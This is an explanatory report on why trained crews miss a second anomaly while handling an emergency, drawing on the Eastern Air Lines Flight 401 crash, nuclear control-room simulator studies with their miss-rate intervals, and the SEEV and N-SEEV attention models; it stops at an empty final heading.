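# Noticing a second anomaly while responding to an emergency

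## What it means to miss a second anomaly during an emergency

People who run aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and operating theatres sometimes fail to notice in time that one part of the system is going wrong while they are busy with a known fault in another. This can happen even to trained crews. In the best-known case, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, the crew was fully qualified and the aircraft was sound apart from two burned-out light bulbs.

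### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner was approaching Miami from New York with 163 passengers and 13 crew. When the pilots lowered the landing gear, the green light that confirms the nose gear is down and locked did not come on. At 23:34:05 they told the tower they would have to circle. The account of what happened next comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). The board's investigators had a cockpit voice recording and a data recorder that logged 62 measurements.

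Controllers told the crew to climb to 2,000 feet and fly west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer pulled out the lens assembly of the gear light and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer down into the electronics bay under the flight deck to check the gear through an optical sight, and a maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help. Two men were then working on the light and two were trying to check the gear, but nobody had the job of watching the altitude.

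Engine power began to decrease 160 seconds before impact. At 23:40:38, with the aircraft 250 feet below its selected altitude, a half-second chime sounded in the cockpit. Nobody commented on it or corrected the descent. The alert system also had a flashing amber light, but Eastern had set up its aircraft so that the light stayed off below 2,500 feet. The chime was therefore the only altitude alert the crew got, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) points out in its later account, *Lockheed Model L-1011*.

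About a minute later the approach controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display. He asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back to the airport, and he cleared the turn. At 23:42:05 the first officer said that they had done something to the altitude. Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the ground. The nose gear had been down and locked the whole time. Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more later died of their injuries.

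The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and to detect the descent soon enough. How the descent began is less settled than most retellings suggest. In a mode called control wheel steering, the autopilot held the aircraft's pitch steady but let a pilot change it with a light push on the control column. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilot computers was in charge, also switched off altitude hold. The investigators thought it conceivable that the captain pushed the column by accident as he turned to send the second officer below, since the data recorder shows a small downward jolt at about that time. Later one or both pilots pulled the throttles back, probably on purpose to reduce speed, and the aircraft sank. Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in control wheel steering, so they had little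 feel for how light a push could affect the autopilot.

### First emergency, second anomaly, masking

The *first emergency* is the event the crew is already responding to, here a suspected gear failure. The problem turned out to be trivial, but it still counts as the first emergency because it held the crew's attention just as a real failure would have. The *second anomaly* is a further dangerous change, here the loss of height, that needs its own response and is not part of the first emergency as the crew understands it.

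A *miss* means that the crew did not detect the second anomaly, or did not make the required response, within the time allowed. The first officer eventually noticed the altitude, but with seven seconds left, so this still counts as a miss. Studies set the time limit and the required response differently, so a miss rate means very little unless the reader knows which criterion the study used.

A second anomaly is *masked* when the first emergency hides its signs, when its signs look like effects of the first emergency, or when a failed indicator doesn't show them. There was very little masking on Flight 401. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators worked, and anyone who looked at them would have seen the descent. The crew couldn't see the ground because the night was moonless, and the amber light was off by design, but neither was related to the landing gear problem. A crew can miss a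 second anomaly even when it is in plain view, and masking makes it harder to notice.

### Three cases to keep apart

In the simplest case, the second anomaly is independent of the first emergency. Suppose a control-room crew is working on a steam leak when an unrelated cooling pump stops. The signs that the pump has stopped are the same as on a quiet day, but the crew may miss them because they are focused on the leak.

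In another kind of case, the first emergency causes the second anomaly, either physically or through what people do in response. Flight 401 is probably an example. The dead bulbs had no effect on the aircraft's altitude, but the captain may well have accidentally disengaged the altitude hold while giving an order about the landing gear. These cases are harder on the crew because the second anomaly is more likely to appear when they are busy, and its signs are easy to mistake for more of the trouble they already know about.

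Two faults can also share a cause. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Airlines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011, N334EA* (1984) concerns a flight that left Miami for Nassau in May 1983. The low oil pressure light for one engine came on, the crew shut that engine down and turned back, and on the way the lights for the other two engines came on too. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) links the incident to missing O-rings (small seals). The first failure was evidence that the others were coming, though it did not cause them. In a risk estimate, faults with a shared cause belong with faults where one causes the other, because multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were unrelated gives far too low a probability of both occurring.

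In the remaining case, the indicators of the second anomaly have failed. This case can overlap with either of the others, since a fire can cause a new fault and also burn through the cable that would have carried the warning. Watching a failed indicator more closely does not help. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of research on how control-room operators perceive, decide and act, gives the example of a miscalibrated level indicator. Operators may still work out the true level if they notice that the indicator is behaving abnormally and compare it with other readings.

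Flight 401 came close to this case too. The aircraft's two autopilot computers did not match. If the captain's side was in charge, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have switched off altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed it as engaged. The NTSB could not establish which computer was in use. It thought the first officer's side was more likely because pilots testified that this was the usual practice, so it concluded that the mismatch was not critical. That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes the crew followed the usual practice.

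A miss rate measured in one of these cases does not apply to the others. For example, a study in which every instrument works provides no estimate of how well crews perform when an instrument is wrong.

### Four points at which detection can fail

Between a sign appearing and a crew acting on it, things can go wrong in four places.

1. Nobody looks at the sign.
2. Somebody looks at it, or is within earshot, and does not notice it.
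3. Somebody notices it and puts it off.
4. Somebody notices it and blames it on the first emergency.

The altimeters on Flight 401 are an example of a sign nobody looked at. *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (Iani and Wickens, 2004) treats the crash as a classic failure to keep tasks in their proper order, with flying the aircraft first. It also discusses *attentional tunnelling*, or staying on one display, hypothesis or task for longer than is justified given the risk of neglecting the others. Even a simple task can have this effect if it is absorbing, as dealing with a jammed lens can be.

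Earlier on the same flight, the aircraft lost 100 feet, and the pilots took about half a minute to correct it. They did so just as the controller asked for a new heading, which required the first officer to attend to the autopilot panel. The request seems to have brought his eyes back to the instruments. During the final descent, no such request came until it was nearly too late.

The chime is the most likely example of a sign that reached people who did not notice it. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to see a visible but unexpected thing because attention is elsewhere, and *inattentional deafness* is the same failure with a sound. The NTSB found that the crew did not hear the chime. However, the recordings show only that nobody mentioned it or responded to it, and they would be the same if a pilot had heard it and let it pass. Accident recordings often leave this kind of doubt, which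 matters because a louder chime would not help someone who heard the first one and dismissed it.

Postponing a response to a sign of a second anomaly can be sensible. The NRC describes an operator who is absorbed in an important part of a plant's recovery and chooses to leave certain alarms until a more pressing issue is resolved. This is good practice if the alarms can wait, but the operator may not know whether they can. Experimenters have also found that people tend to finish dealing with one fault before turning to the next, even when the new fault is more urgent, which they call *cognitive lockup*.

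The controller saw an altitude of 900 feet for Flight 401 and had good reason to dismiss it. His equipment was known to show false altitudes for up to three sweeps of the radar, he had five other flights to look after, and the crew's prompt reply sounded normal. No one on the flight blamed the descent on the landing gear, but in an emergency the first fault makes it easy to explain away a second, because almost any odd reading could be one of the first fault's effects.

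The NRC instead separates signs that people do not perceive, signs they do not attend to, and signs they misperceive, for example by reading a pump as running when it is off. It treats misunderstanding what a sign means as a later stage. The four-point version is cruder, but each of its points calls for a different remedy.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident reports are the best source on how a miss unfolds among working professionals whose lives are at stake, but a poor source on how often it happens. Investigation boards write reports about crashes, not about crews that worked on a bulb, checked the altimeter and climbed back up. Woods and colleagues argue that flawed handling may be much more common than visible failure, since backup systems and alert operators catch most slips before they do harm. Flight 401 supplies one miss and one catch, the earlier 100-foot deviation,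 and neither would be widely known if the plane had landed safely.

The people who write and read these reports also know how the emergency ended. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about a historical event and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had first been told the supposed outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even though they were instructed to ignore it. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney found a similar effect in anaesthetists, who judged identical care as substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the patient did not. According to Woods and colleagues, who review this work, warning people about the bias does not remove it. Asking them to explain how other outcomes could have happened works somewhat better.

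The NTSB concludes that the instruments and the chime should have alerted the crew. That is a fair standard for pilots, but it is much less useful as a prediction of what a crew would do, because a crew may not find or understand the data available to them at the time. Retellings can also mislead. A training video re-enacts the flight in a simulator with the amber light flashing, and the FAA cautions that viewers may conclude the crew missed two warnings when there was only one short tone.

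Simulator studies solve much of this. The experimenter chooses the second anomaly, knows exactly when it began, decides in advance what counts as a miss, and counts the catches as well as the misses. Their weakness is small samples, because working crews are hard to recruit. If five crews face a fault and all five catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, since at that rate all five would catch it about one time in twenty. Crews in a simulator also tend to expect something to go wrong.

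The experiment by Iani and Wickens illustrates the limits of such results. Forty pilots, with an average age of 22 and about 430 flying hours, flew approaches in a simulator, and on the last one a storm unexpectedly changed course. The experimenters varied the display, how the change was signalled and how much it mattered, with five pilots in each combination. Afterwards they asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change. With an ordinary display and only a visual sign, none of ten had. With a display that drew the flight path as a tunnel and a spoken warning from air traffic control, eight of ten had. The experimenters had expected the tunnel to absorb pilots and make them notice less. Pilots with the tunnel noticed more, which is a good argument for testing displays rather than reasoning about them. However, none in ten is compatible with a true rate of about a quarter, a question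 asked after the flight measures memory as well as noticing, and these pilots were not in an emergency.

Laboratory tasks allow many more trials and much tighter control, often with students as participants. Woods and colleagues doubt that the momentary reasoning of college students on artificial tasks explains much about disasters. The NRC is more willing to use laboratory findings, because it holds that seeing and hearing work much the same way in everyone. It also reports field studies by Mumaw and colleagues, who found that plant operators have to pick out the relevant readings from thousands and develop their own strategies for doing so. Operators rarely have to spot a faint signal against a quiet background, which is the typical laboratory problem. So laboratory findings probably apply well to whether a person can detect a given light or tone, but much less well to where an experienced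 operator will think to look.

### The practical question

Somebody who has to set up a monitoring operation, or judge one, needs to know how likely a miss is here, with these people and these displays, and which change would reduce it. For one person and one sign, the chance of a catch is roughly a product:

P(catch) = P(looks) × P(notices, having looked) × P(does not blame it on the first emergency, having noticed) × P(acts in time, given all that)

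Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step works nine times in ten, so the person catches about two anomalies in three. If the first emergency is so absorbing that the person looks at the right display only half the time, the chance of catching an anomaly falls to 36 per cent. If the display were so clear that anyone who looked at it noticed the anomaly, the chance would rise only to about 41 per cent. Making sure that somebody looks would raise it to 73 per cent, even with the original display.

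After Flight 401, the NTSB recommended that the amber light also flash at low altitude, and that the FAA consider procedures for controllers to help crews who drift from their altitude. It also found that the captain had not ensured that one pilot was watching the flight at all times. Either change, or a pilot watching the flight, might have saved the aircraft. We cannot tell from this accident alone which would save the most aircraft in future, because that depends on how often each step fails among crews who never appear in an accident report.

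## Estimating how often trained crews miss a second anomaly

The best counts of missed second anomalies come from nuclear control-room simulators, where licensed crews work with emergency procedures much like their own. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports on 14 crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports on four crews at an American training simulator.

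Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that estimates how likely people are to fail at something the plant needs them to do. Both studies were designed to compare analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews, so they count *human failure events*, which are required actions that a crew either does not take or takes after a set time limit. In several of the failures below, the crew spotted the second anomaly but acted too late.

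Most of the scenarios involve a steam generator. In a pressurised water reactor, water heated by the core flows through thin tubes inside the steam generators and boils separate water around them, making steam to drive the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side. The crew must identify the leaking generator and close it off before it overfills and vents to the atmosphere. A break normally sets off radiation alarms on the steam side, raises the water level in one generator, and lowers the pressure in the reactor's own cooling system.

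### A tube rupture behind a steam-line break

Each Halden crew had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator who read the procedures, and an assistant who carried out most of the actions. All 14 crews came from the same plant, where operators practise tube ruptures in the simulator about twice a year. The supervisors had held the post for an average of nearly eight years.

In the plain version of the scenario, a tube broke and nothing else went wrong. Crews had 20 minutes to identify and isolate the leaking generator. One of the 14 crews missed the limit by 89 seconds. Another took slightly longer than that, but Bye and colleagues did not count it as a miss because the crew had correctly started with a procedure for small leaks, which delayed the shutdown.

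In a harder version, the same crews faced a large steam-line break at almost the same moment as the tube rupture. The break triggered an automatic reactor shutdown, and valves on the steam lines then closed, as they should. The remaining radiation indications on the steam side failed without the crews knowing. This time the crews had 25 minutes, and seven of the 14 missed the limit.

The steam-line break was the first emergency and the tube rupture was the second anomaly. The rupture was masked partly because the plant's early behaviour was typical of a broken steam line, so crews had no reason to suspect a second fault. The radiation indications were also dead. The emergency procedure has the crew check for radiation and move to the tube-rupture procedure if it is high, so a crew that followed this step to the letter had no reason to move. Most crews moved because they noticed that the level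 in one steam generator kept rising and worked out for themselves what it meant.

All 14 crews eventually isolated the generator. Seven were late, four of them by less than four minutes and the slowest by more than 20. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the time limit. With the 20-minute limit from the plain version, 13 of the 14 crews would have counted as misses. With a 30-minute limit, three would have, and with a 35-minute limit, only one.

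The times are much stronger evidence than the misses that the harder version made a difference. Every crew was slower in the harder version, by between just under two minutes and 31 minutes, and the average rose from about 16 minutes to about 27. If the harder version had made no difference, the chance of all 14 crews shifting in the same direction would be about one in 8,000. Seven crews missed only in the harder version and one missed only in the plain version, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Anyone who runs a similar test should record how long each crew took, because a pass or fail mark discards most of the information.

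### A relief valve that showed closed

Later in the same scenario, the crews opened a relief valve to bring down the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then ordered it shut. The valve stuck slightly open and kept leaking at about 6 per cent flow. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve open, while the other seven had one that showed it closed. Every crew had to respond within five minutes by ordering a second valve on the same line, called a block valve, to be closed.

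All seven crews with the true indicator gave the order within the limit. Five took 30 seconds or less, and the slowest took just under three minutes. All seven crews with the false indicator missed the limit. One gave the order 53 seconds late, three gave it after 18, 23 and 33 minutes, and three never gave it.

This is the cleanest comparison in either study, because both groups had the same leak in the same scenario and differed in what one indicator showed. The crews that missed the leak were not simply the weaker ones, since five of those seven had isolated the ruptured generator within the limit earlier in the scenario, compared with two of the seven that caught it.

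Bye and colleagues conclude that the crews had no obvious reason to investigate the valve during those five minutes, so seven out of seven should not be read as a failure of attention. There were other signs of the leak, mainly the rising temperature and level in the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge. But the tank's alarm goes off whenever a crew uses the valve, and it had cleared by this point, so somebody would have had to decide to check the tank. The next procedure step was to check whether the reactor's pressure was rising. For most crews it was rising or steady, so they correctly carried on.

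One of the crews that never closed the block valve still handled the leak reasonably well. It noticed the falling pressure after the five minutes had passed and moved fairly quickly to the right procedure for a continuing loss of coolant. Another crew never understood that it had a valve problem. It misread a reference page that would have sent it to the same procedure, and it was still following the wrong procedure when the simulation ended.

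### Smaller faults along the way

Some second anomalies came from the crews' own actions. After isolating the generator in the plain scenario, the crews had to cool the reactor quickly, and the procedure called for releasing steam at the maximum rate. Four crews did so under conditions that set off an automatic protection system, which closed the steam lines. Three of the four did not immediately recognise what had happened and lost time, and one of those three exceeded the 15-minute cooling limit by ten seconds. These crews knew that releasing steam fast could trigger automatic protection, but the procedure step contained no warning.

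Noticing a second fault can also distract a crew from the first. In the harder scenario, an electrical failure stopped one of the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant, which made one method of lowering the pressure much less effective. The problem was minor because the relief valve could do the job, but it distracted two crews from lowering the pressure. One of them spent five minutes in a meeting about the pump without mentioning the relief valve, and took more than 16 minutes over a task with a 15-minute limit. If a monitoring operation sends people to investigate every new irregularity, the harm to its handling of the first emergency could be as great as the benefit of catching the second.

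### A failed panel and uncooled pump seals

The American study has a scenario closer to the ordinary picture of a crew that is too busy. Two separate flows of water cool the shaft seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant. If both flows stop, the seals overheat and may fail, letting reactor coolant leak out.

At the start, one of the three cooling-water pumps was out of service. Two minutes in, an electrical distribution panel failed. Each crew had to take manual control of several systems, including the feedwater to two steam generators, and one feedwater valve was stuck open. All four crews quickly recognised the panel failure and saw that a shutdown was coming. When the reactor shut down, unrelated faults disabled the remaining cooling-water pumps and the pumps that supply the seals. Each crew then had to stop the main coolant pumps and start a small backup pump before the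 seals reached 230 degrees Fahrenheit.

All four crews failed because none started the backup pump, though the times show that all four noticed the seals had lost cooling. The times are in minutes and seconds, and those in the first, third and fourth columns are measured from the loss of cooling.

| Crew | Noticed the loss | Time left when it noticed | Stopped the main pumps | Seals passed the limit |
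|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 6:18 | 1:15 | 8:39 | 7:33 |
| R | 6:03 | 1:20 | 6:45 | 7:23 |
| S | 4:12 | 3:40 | 4:49 | 7:52 |
| T | 6:15 | 2:15 | 7:29 | 8:30 |

Late detection left the crews very little time to respond. They took too long to work through the procedures that contained the instruction to start the backup pump. In two crews, someone suggested starting the pump, but the crew did not start it in time. A third crew did not treat the seals as a priority.

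Forester and colleagues attribute the delay in noticing to the many alarms and tasks that followed the panel failure and the shutdown. They also think that better scanning of the control boards and closer checking of alarms could have revealed the problem earlier. They list the crews' habit of pausing after the immediate actions, to check whether anything else needed quick attention, among the things that helped them notice it. This is the best evidence in either study that being absorbed in a first emergency delays detection of a second anomaly. But the delay may have had other causes, because the failed panel also removed many of the indications for one set of safety equipment, and the crews had practised losing seal cooling only as part of a general power failure.

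### A tube rupture after a loss of feedwater

In another American scenario, the steam generators lost their main water supply and three of the four backup pumps failed. The remaining pump showed full flow, but a valve left open was diverting its water, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. The crew could easily have believed that one generator was still getting water.

All four crews noticed that the level in that generator was falling while the flow reading indicated it should be filling, and they questioned the reading. They then started the emergency method of cooling, which injects water into the reactor system and lets it out through relief valves, 10 to 17 minutes after shutdown, well within the 45-minute limit. At Halden, a false reading had misled all seven crews dealing with the leaking relief valve, but here the crews were already watching the reading that contradicted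 the false one. Valves had also been left in the wrong position at their plant before, and they had trained for it.

Once each crew had restored some feedwater, the instructors broke a tube in the first generator to receive it. Three of the four crews failed to isolate that generator and control the pressure within 40 minutes. The time limit was meant to keep the generator's relief valve from opening, and only one of the three let it open. The other two finished late but kept the valve shut.

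These crews also identified the rupture, three of the four while still working through the procedure for lost feedwater, which had priority over the tube-rupture procedure. They then met the conditions for another high-priority procedure, for stress on the reactor vessel. Two crews isolated the generator using their own knowledge, supported by the plant's general guide to its procedures, and never opened the tube-rupture procedure. Some operators said afterwards that they felt they were in a no-win situation.

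In a third scenario, a tube rupture on its own, none of three crews failed. (A simulator fault kept the fourth crew out.) Comparing this with three failures in four exaggerates the difference, because crews facing the plain rupture had until the relief valve opened, which Forester and colleagues expected to take two or three hours. The three crews took between 35 and 42 minutes to isolate the generator, cool the reactor and reduce the pressure, so a 40-minute limit would have been tight for them too. A fairer test is whether the relief valve opened, which happened to one crew in four, compared with none of the three facing the plain rupture.

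### How much the counts pin down

For small samples, the *exact 95 per cent interval* gives a reliable range for the true miss rate. Suppose k of n crews missed the second anomaly. The lower end is the rate at which k or more misses would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If all seven crews miss, for example, the lower end is the rate p for which p⁷ = 0.025, which is 59 per cent.

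| Situation | Study | Required within | Misses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture alone | Bye and colleagues | 20 minutes | 1 of 14 | 0.2 to 34% |
| Tube rupture with steam-line break, radiation indications failed | Bye and colleagues | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 | 23 to 77% |
| Leaking relief valve shown as closed | Bye and colleagues | 5 minutes | 7 of 7 | 59 to 100% |
| Leaking relief valve shown as open | Bye and colleagues | 5 minutes | 0 of 7 | 0 to 41% |
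| Lost seal cooling after panel failure | Forester and colleagues | Before seals pass 230°F | 4 of 4 | 40 to 100% |
| Lost feedwater behind a false flow reading | Forester and colleagues | 45 minutes | 0 of 4 | 0 to 60% |
| Tube rupture after loss of feedwater | Forester and colleagues | 40 minutes | 3 of 4 | 19 to 99% |
| Tube rupture alone | Forester and colleagues | Before relief valve opens | 0 of 3 | 0 to 71% |

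Most of these ranges are too wide to use in a risk calculation, but they do rule out some claims. Crews given five minutes missed the leak in seven of seven cases when the valve's indicator was wrong, which rules out the claim that they nearly always catch it. Three successes in three are too few to show that crews reliably handle a plain tube rupture, although they probably do.

The intervals also account only for chance variation in which crews failed. They are calculated as if the crews were a random sample from a larger population, but all the Halden crews came from one plant and all the American crews from another.

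### Blaming the sign on the first emergency

The feedwater scenario shows most clearly how a crew can see a sign of a second anomaly without recognizing it. The crews were pumping water into a steam generator to fill it, and a broken tube was also letting water in. The level rose, as the crews intended. No radiation alarms indicated the broken tube, because very little steam was leaving the generator.

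The crews stopped pumping between 11 and 23 minutes after the tube broke because the level was high enough and they wanted to feed the other generators, not because they suspected a leak. When the level kept rising, all four crews quickly suspected a tube rupture. They checked the radiation readings and found them slightly raised, but too low to set off an alarm. One of the plant's trainers said some crews might have made the diagnosis earlier if they had stopped pumping as soon as they could.

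It is tempting to call the earlier explanation careless, but a little probability shows that it was sound. What a sign is worth depends on how much more likely it is with the second anomaly than without it:

odds of a second anomaly after the sign = odds before × P(sign, if there is a second anomaly) ÷ P(sign, if there is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew starts by thinking there is a 1 per cent chance of a ruptured tube. While the crew is pumping water in, the level is certain to rise if there is a rupture and 95 per cent likely to rise if there isn't, so seeing it rise leaves the chance at about 1 per cent. Once the pumping stops, a continued rise might be only 5 per cent likely without a rupture, so the same gauge movement now raises the chance to about 17 per cent. If a slightly raised radiation reading is ten times likelier with a rupture than without one, seeing it raises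 the chance to about 67 per cent.

A crew can reason correctly in blaming a sign on the first emergency and still be wrong. Telling people to be more suspicious won't help much if either explanation would account for the sign. They need to find a sign that the first emergency would not produce, or remove the supposed cause and see whether the sign goes away too. Crews can often remove the supposed cause because it is something they are doing.

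The Halden crews with the leaking relief valve had the same difficulty. One crew was running a water spray, which lowers the pressure in the reactor system, and at first thought the spray was causing the pressure to fall. Another had been dealing with trouble on the steam side for most of the scenario and at first attributed what it saw to a problem there. That crew took a long time to look closely at the collecting tank, and even then did not at first connect the tank's behaviour with a leak. These two crews closed the block valve after 23 and 33 minutes.

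In the American scenario, one crew noticed steam flowing from the ruptured generator, whose relief valve was open, but did not connect it with the falling pressure in the reactor system. The crew relied on a momentary reading of the pressure trend, moved to a different procedure, and left the last high-pressure injection pump running. The release continued for about ten more minutes. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a paper that reviews both studies, describes this as a wider problem. Operators have to decide whether a change in the plant results from something they or an automatic system did, or from a new fault, and they sometimes stop watching a trend before they can tell which. The paper also suggests that some operators cope with stressful situations by following procedures literally, to reduce mental effort.

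Most of the Halden crews that found the hidden tube rupture did so by interpreting the plant's condition, after they had already passed the procedure step designed to catch it. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis reported something similar in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). They studied 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants. The emergencies were a leak from the reactor's coolant system into a connected system and a loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat. In a number of cases, the crews handled parts of the event that the procedures did not fully cover because they had worked out for themselves what was wrong and planned accordingly. The study gives no miss rate for second anomalies, but it is good evidence against assuming that crews only carry out procedure steps.

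This kind of reasoning sometimes fails. In a 1999 field study of process-control operators, nobody correctly diagnosed either of the two scenarios that combined several faults. The result is consistent with the reactor studies, but two scenarios are far too few to estimate a rate. A wrong diagnosis also need not lead to a wrong response, since an operator can often make a plant safe without knowing everything that has broken.

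### Carrying the figures over to another operation

The experimenters made these scenarios hard on purpose. In its account of the first phase at Halden, the NRC explains that crews rarely fail at the tasks in ordinary risk assessments and that simulator time is limited. With only 14 crews, a realistic level of difficulty would probably have produced almost no failures to study. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* warns that some of the scenarios contain far more difficulties than those in standard risk assessments, and that readers should not take the results as a picture of everyday safety. The results therefore don't show that half of all second anomalies in plants go unhandled.

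The time limits were also strict. An ordinary risk assessment usually counts a failure when the plant has changed irreversibly in a way that makes core damage more likely. At Halden, a crew failed if it was slower than its trainers would expect, and many of the crews that failed completed the task later. In another set of Halden scenarios, crews had to start the emergency cooling method after losing all feedwater. In the hard version, two of the three generator level gauges were stuck above the level at which the procedure called for starting it. All ten crews counted had started it no later than 25 minutes after the generators ran dry. Whether such a delay counts as a miss depends on how long the process can wait, so anyone applying these figures to another system has to know that limit first.

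A harder problem is that the difficult scenarios changed several things at once. The steam-line break gave the Halden crews more to do and changed the plant's behaviour, and the radiation indications were also dead in that scenario. The panel failure in the American study set off many alarms and blanked out instruments. To measure the effect of being busy with a first emergency, an experimenter would need crews in four conditions: with and without a first emergency, each with and without working indications of the second anomaly. Neither study did this, so neither isolates the effect of being busy. The relief-valve comparison does isolate the effect of a wrong indicator, which is very large.

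This should influence where a monitoring operation directs its first effort. These studies give good reason to expect even skilled crews to miss a second anomaly when its main indication can fail or mislead. They provide much less evidence about crews who have a clear indication and are merely busy, though it is mildly encouraging that crews caught the relief valve shown as open in seven out of seven cases.

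*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes a trial in which 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, handled a small tube rupture in a simulated digital control room. The experimenters tracked eye movements, matched them to the simulator's logs, and paused the scenario twice to question participants about the state of the plant. The scenario had no second fault, so the trial gives no miss rate for one. The same measurements in a two-fault scenario could show whether a crew never looked at a sign of the second fault or looked and explained it away. Older counts often don't distinguish between these.

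Expert judgement is not a safe substitute for testing crews. Analysts in both studies estimated the chance of failure for each task without knowing how the crews had done. They generally recognised which tasks were harder, but *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* reports that they tended to underestimate the failure rates for the hardest ones. Those included the masked tube rupture and the relief valve shown as closed at Halden, and the lost seal cooling in the American study. For most of the American tasks, teams' estimates of the same failure probability differed by a factor of ten or more. If an operation's safety case relies on analysis alone to give a low probability of missing a masked second anomaly, that figure is probably too optimistic.

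## Checking whether the sign can be seen and heard under load

Before testing a whole crew, an operation can check whether a person busy with an emergency would look at the sign of a second anomaly and take it in. The American crews were slow to notice that their pump seals had lost cooling, but their times don't show whether nobody looked at the right readings or somebody looked and took nothing in. Moving a panal might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

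### Where people look

SEEV is a model of how people divide their looks among displays. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA computer simulation of pilots at work, using this equation:

P(look at a display) = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

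The small letters are weights for how strongly each factor affects where the person looks. Salience is how much an event stands out, so a panel has none until something on it flashes or changes. Effort is the angle the person has to turn through, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. Expectancy is how often the display usually changes, from 0 for never to 1 for often. To get a display's value, the analyst multiplies the importance of each current task by the display's relevance to it and adds the results. In an example by Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. This gives the front window a value of 0.5 and the main flight instruments a value of 0.08.

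A display's value therefore depends on what the person is trying to do, and an emergency changes that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one operator has three panels, for steam, the reactor and seal cooling. On a quiet shift, the operator's only task is to watch the plant. When a steam leak starts, the operator moves to the steam panel and gives the leak an importance of 0.8 and watching the plant 0.2. Expectancy and value each have a weight of 1, and effort has a weight of 0.25. Nothing is flashing, so salience doesn't affect the scores. Each panel's share of the operator's looks is its score divided by the total for all three panels.

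| Panel | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, quiet shift | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Reactor, quiet shift | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Seal cooling, quiet shift | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 23% |
| Steam, during the leak | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.64 | 62% |
| Reactor, during the leak | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 33% |
| Seal cooling, during the leak | 0.33 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 5% |

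The seal-cooling panel has not changed, but its share of the operator's looks has dropped from 23 per cent to 5. If the operator looks twice a second and each look is independent of the last, the chance of at least one look at that panel within 7.5 seconds falls from 98 per cent to 51. Moving the panel to within about 22 degrees of the steam panel would raise the chance to 83 per cent. Persuading the operator to treat watching the plant as equal in importance to the leak would raise it to only 66 per cent. These figures depend on the weights chosen, so the example only shows how the factors combine.

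In practice, looks aren't independent of each other, because people settle on one display. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, lists fault management among the conditions that produce attentional tunnelling, along with head-up displays, compelling three-dimensional displays and too much trust in automation. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, adds interest in the task. In studies of phone use at the wheel, real conversations tended to disrupt driving more than artificial tasks meant to imitate their mental demands. A puzzling fault is interesting in the same way, and an operator absorbed in one may go far longer without checking the seal-cooling panel than the calculations above suggest.

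### From looking to noticing

N-SEEV extends the SEEV model to predict whether a person will notice a particular event. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, used it to look for safety problems in planned changes to American air traffic. SEEV moves a simulated eye around a cockpit. The analyst then triggers an event, such as a light coming on, and records how long the eye takes to land on it. A thousand runs give a spread of times, and any run longer than 7.5 seconds counts as a miss.

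The scanning part of the model has good support. It accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in how long pilots looked at each area in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75 per cent in a Boeing 747 simulator. The noticing part has weaker support. Its predictions correlated above 0.95 with the results of one experiment, but the researchers had chosen its settings, including the 7.5 seconds, to fit that experiment. Against separate data, the correlation was 0.73 across six conditions. With only six points, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, which is accurate enough to compare two layouts but not to put a miss rate into a safety case.

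N-SEEV also assumes, often wrongly, that a person who looks at the event in time will notice it. It estimates P(looks) in the product at the start of this report and sets P(notices, having looked) to 1.

For a pilot who has to monitor a display of nearby traffic, the model predicted a 52 per cent chance of missing a wholly unexpected event outside the window. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the pilot also had an engine failure to deal with. Wickens and colleagues represented the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view, so the higher figure depends on the assumption that emergencies narrow attention and is not evidence that they do.

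### How often pilots miss the unexpected

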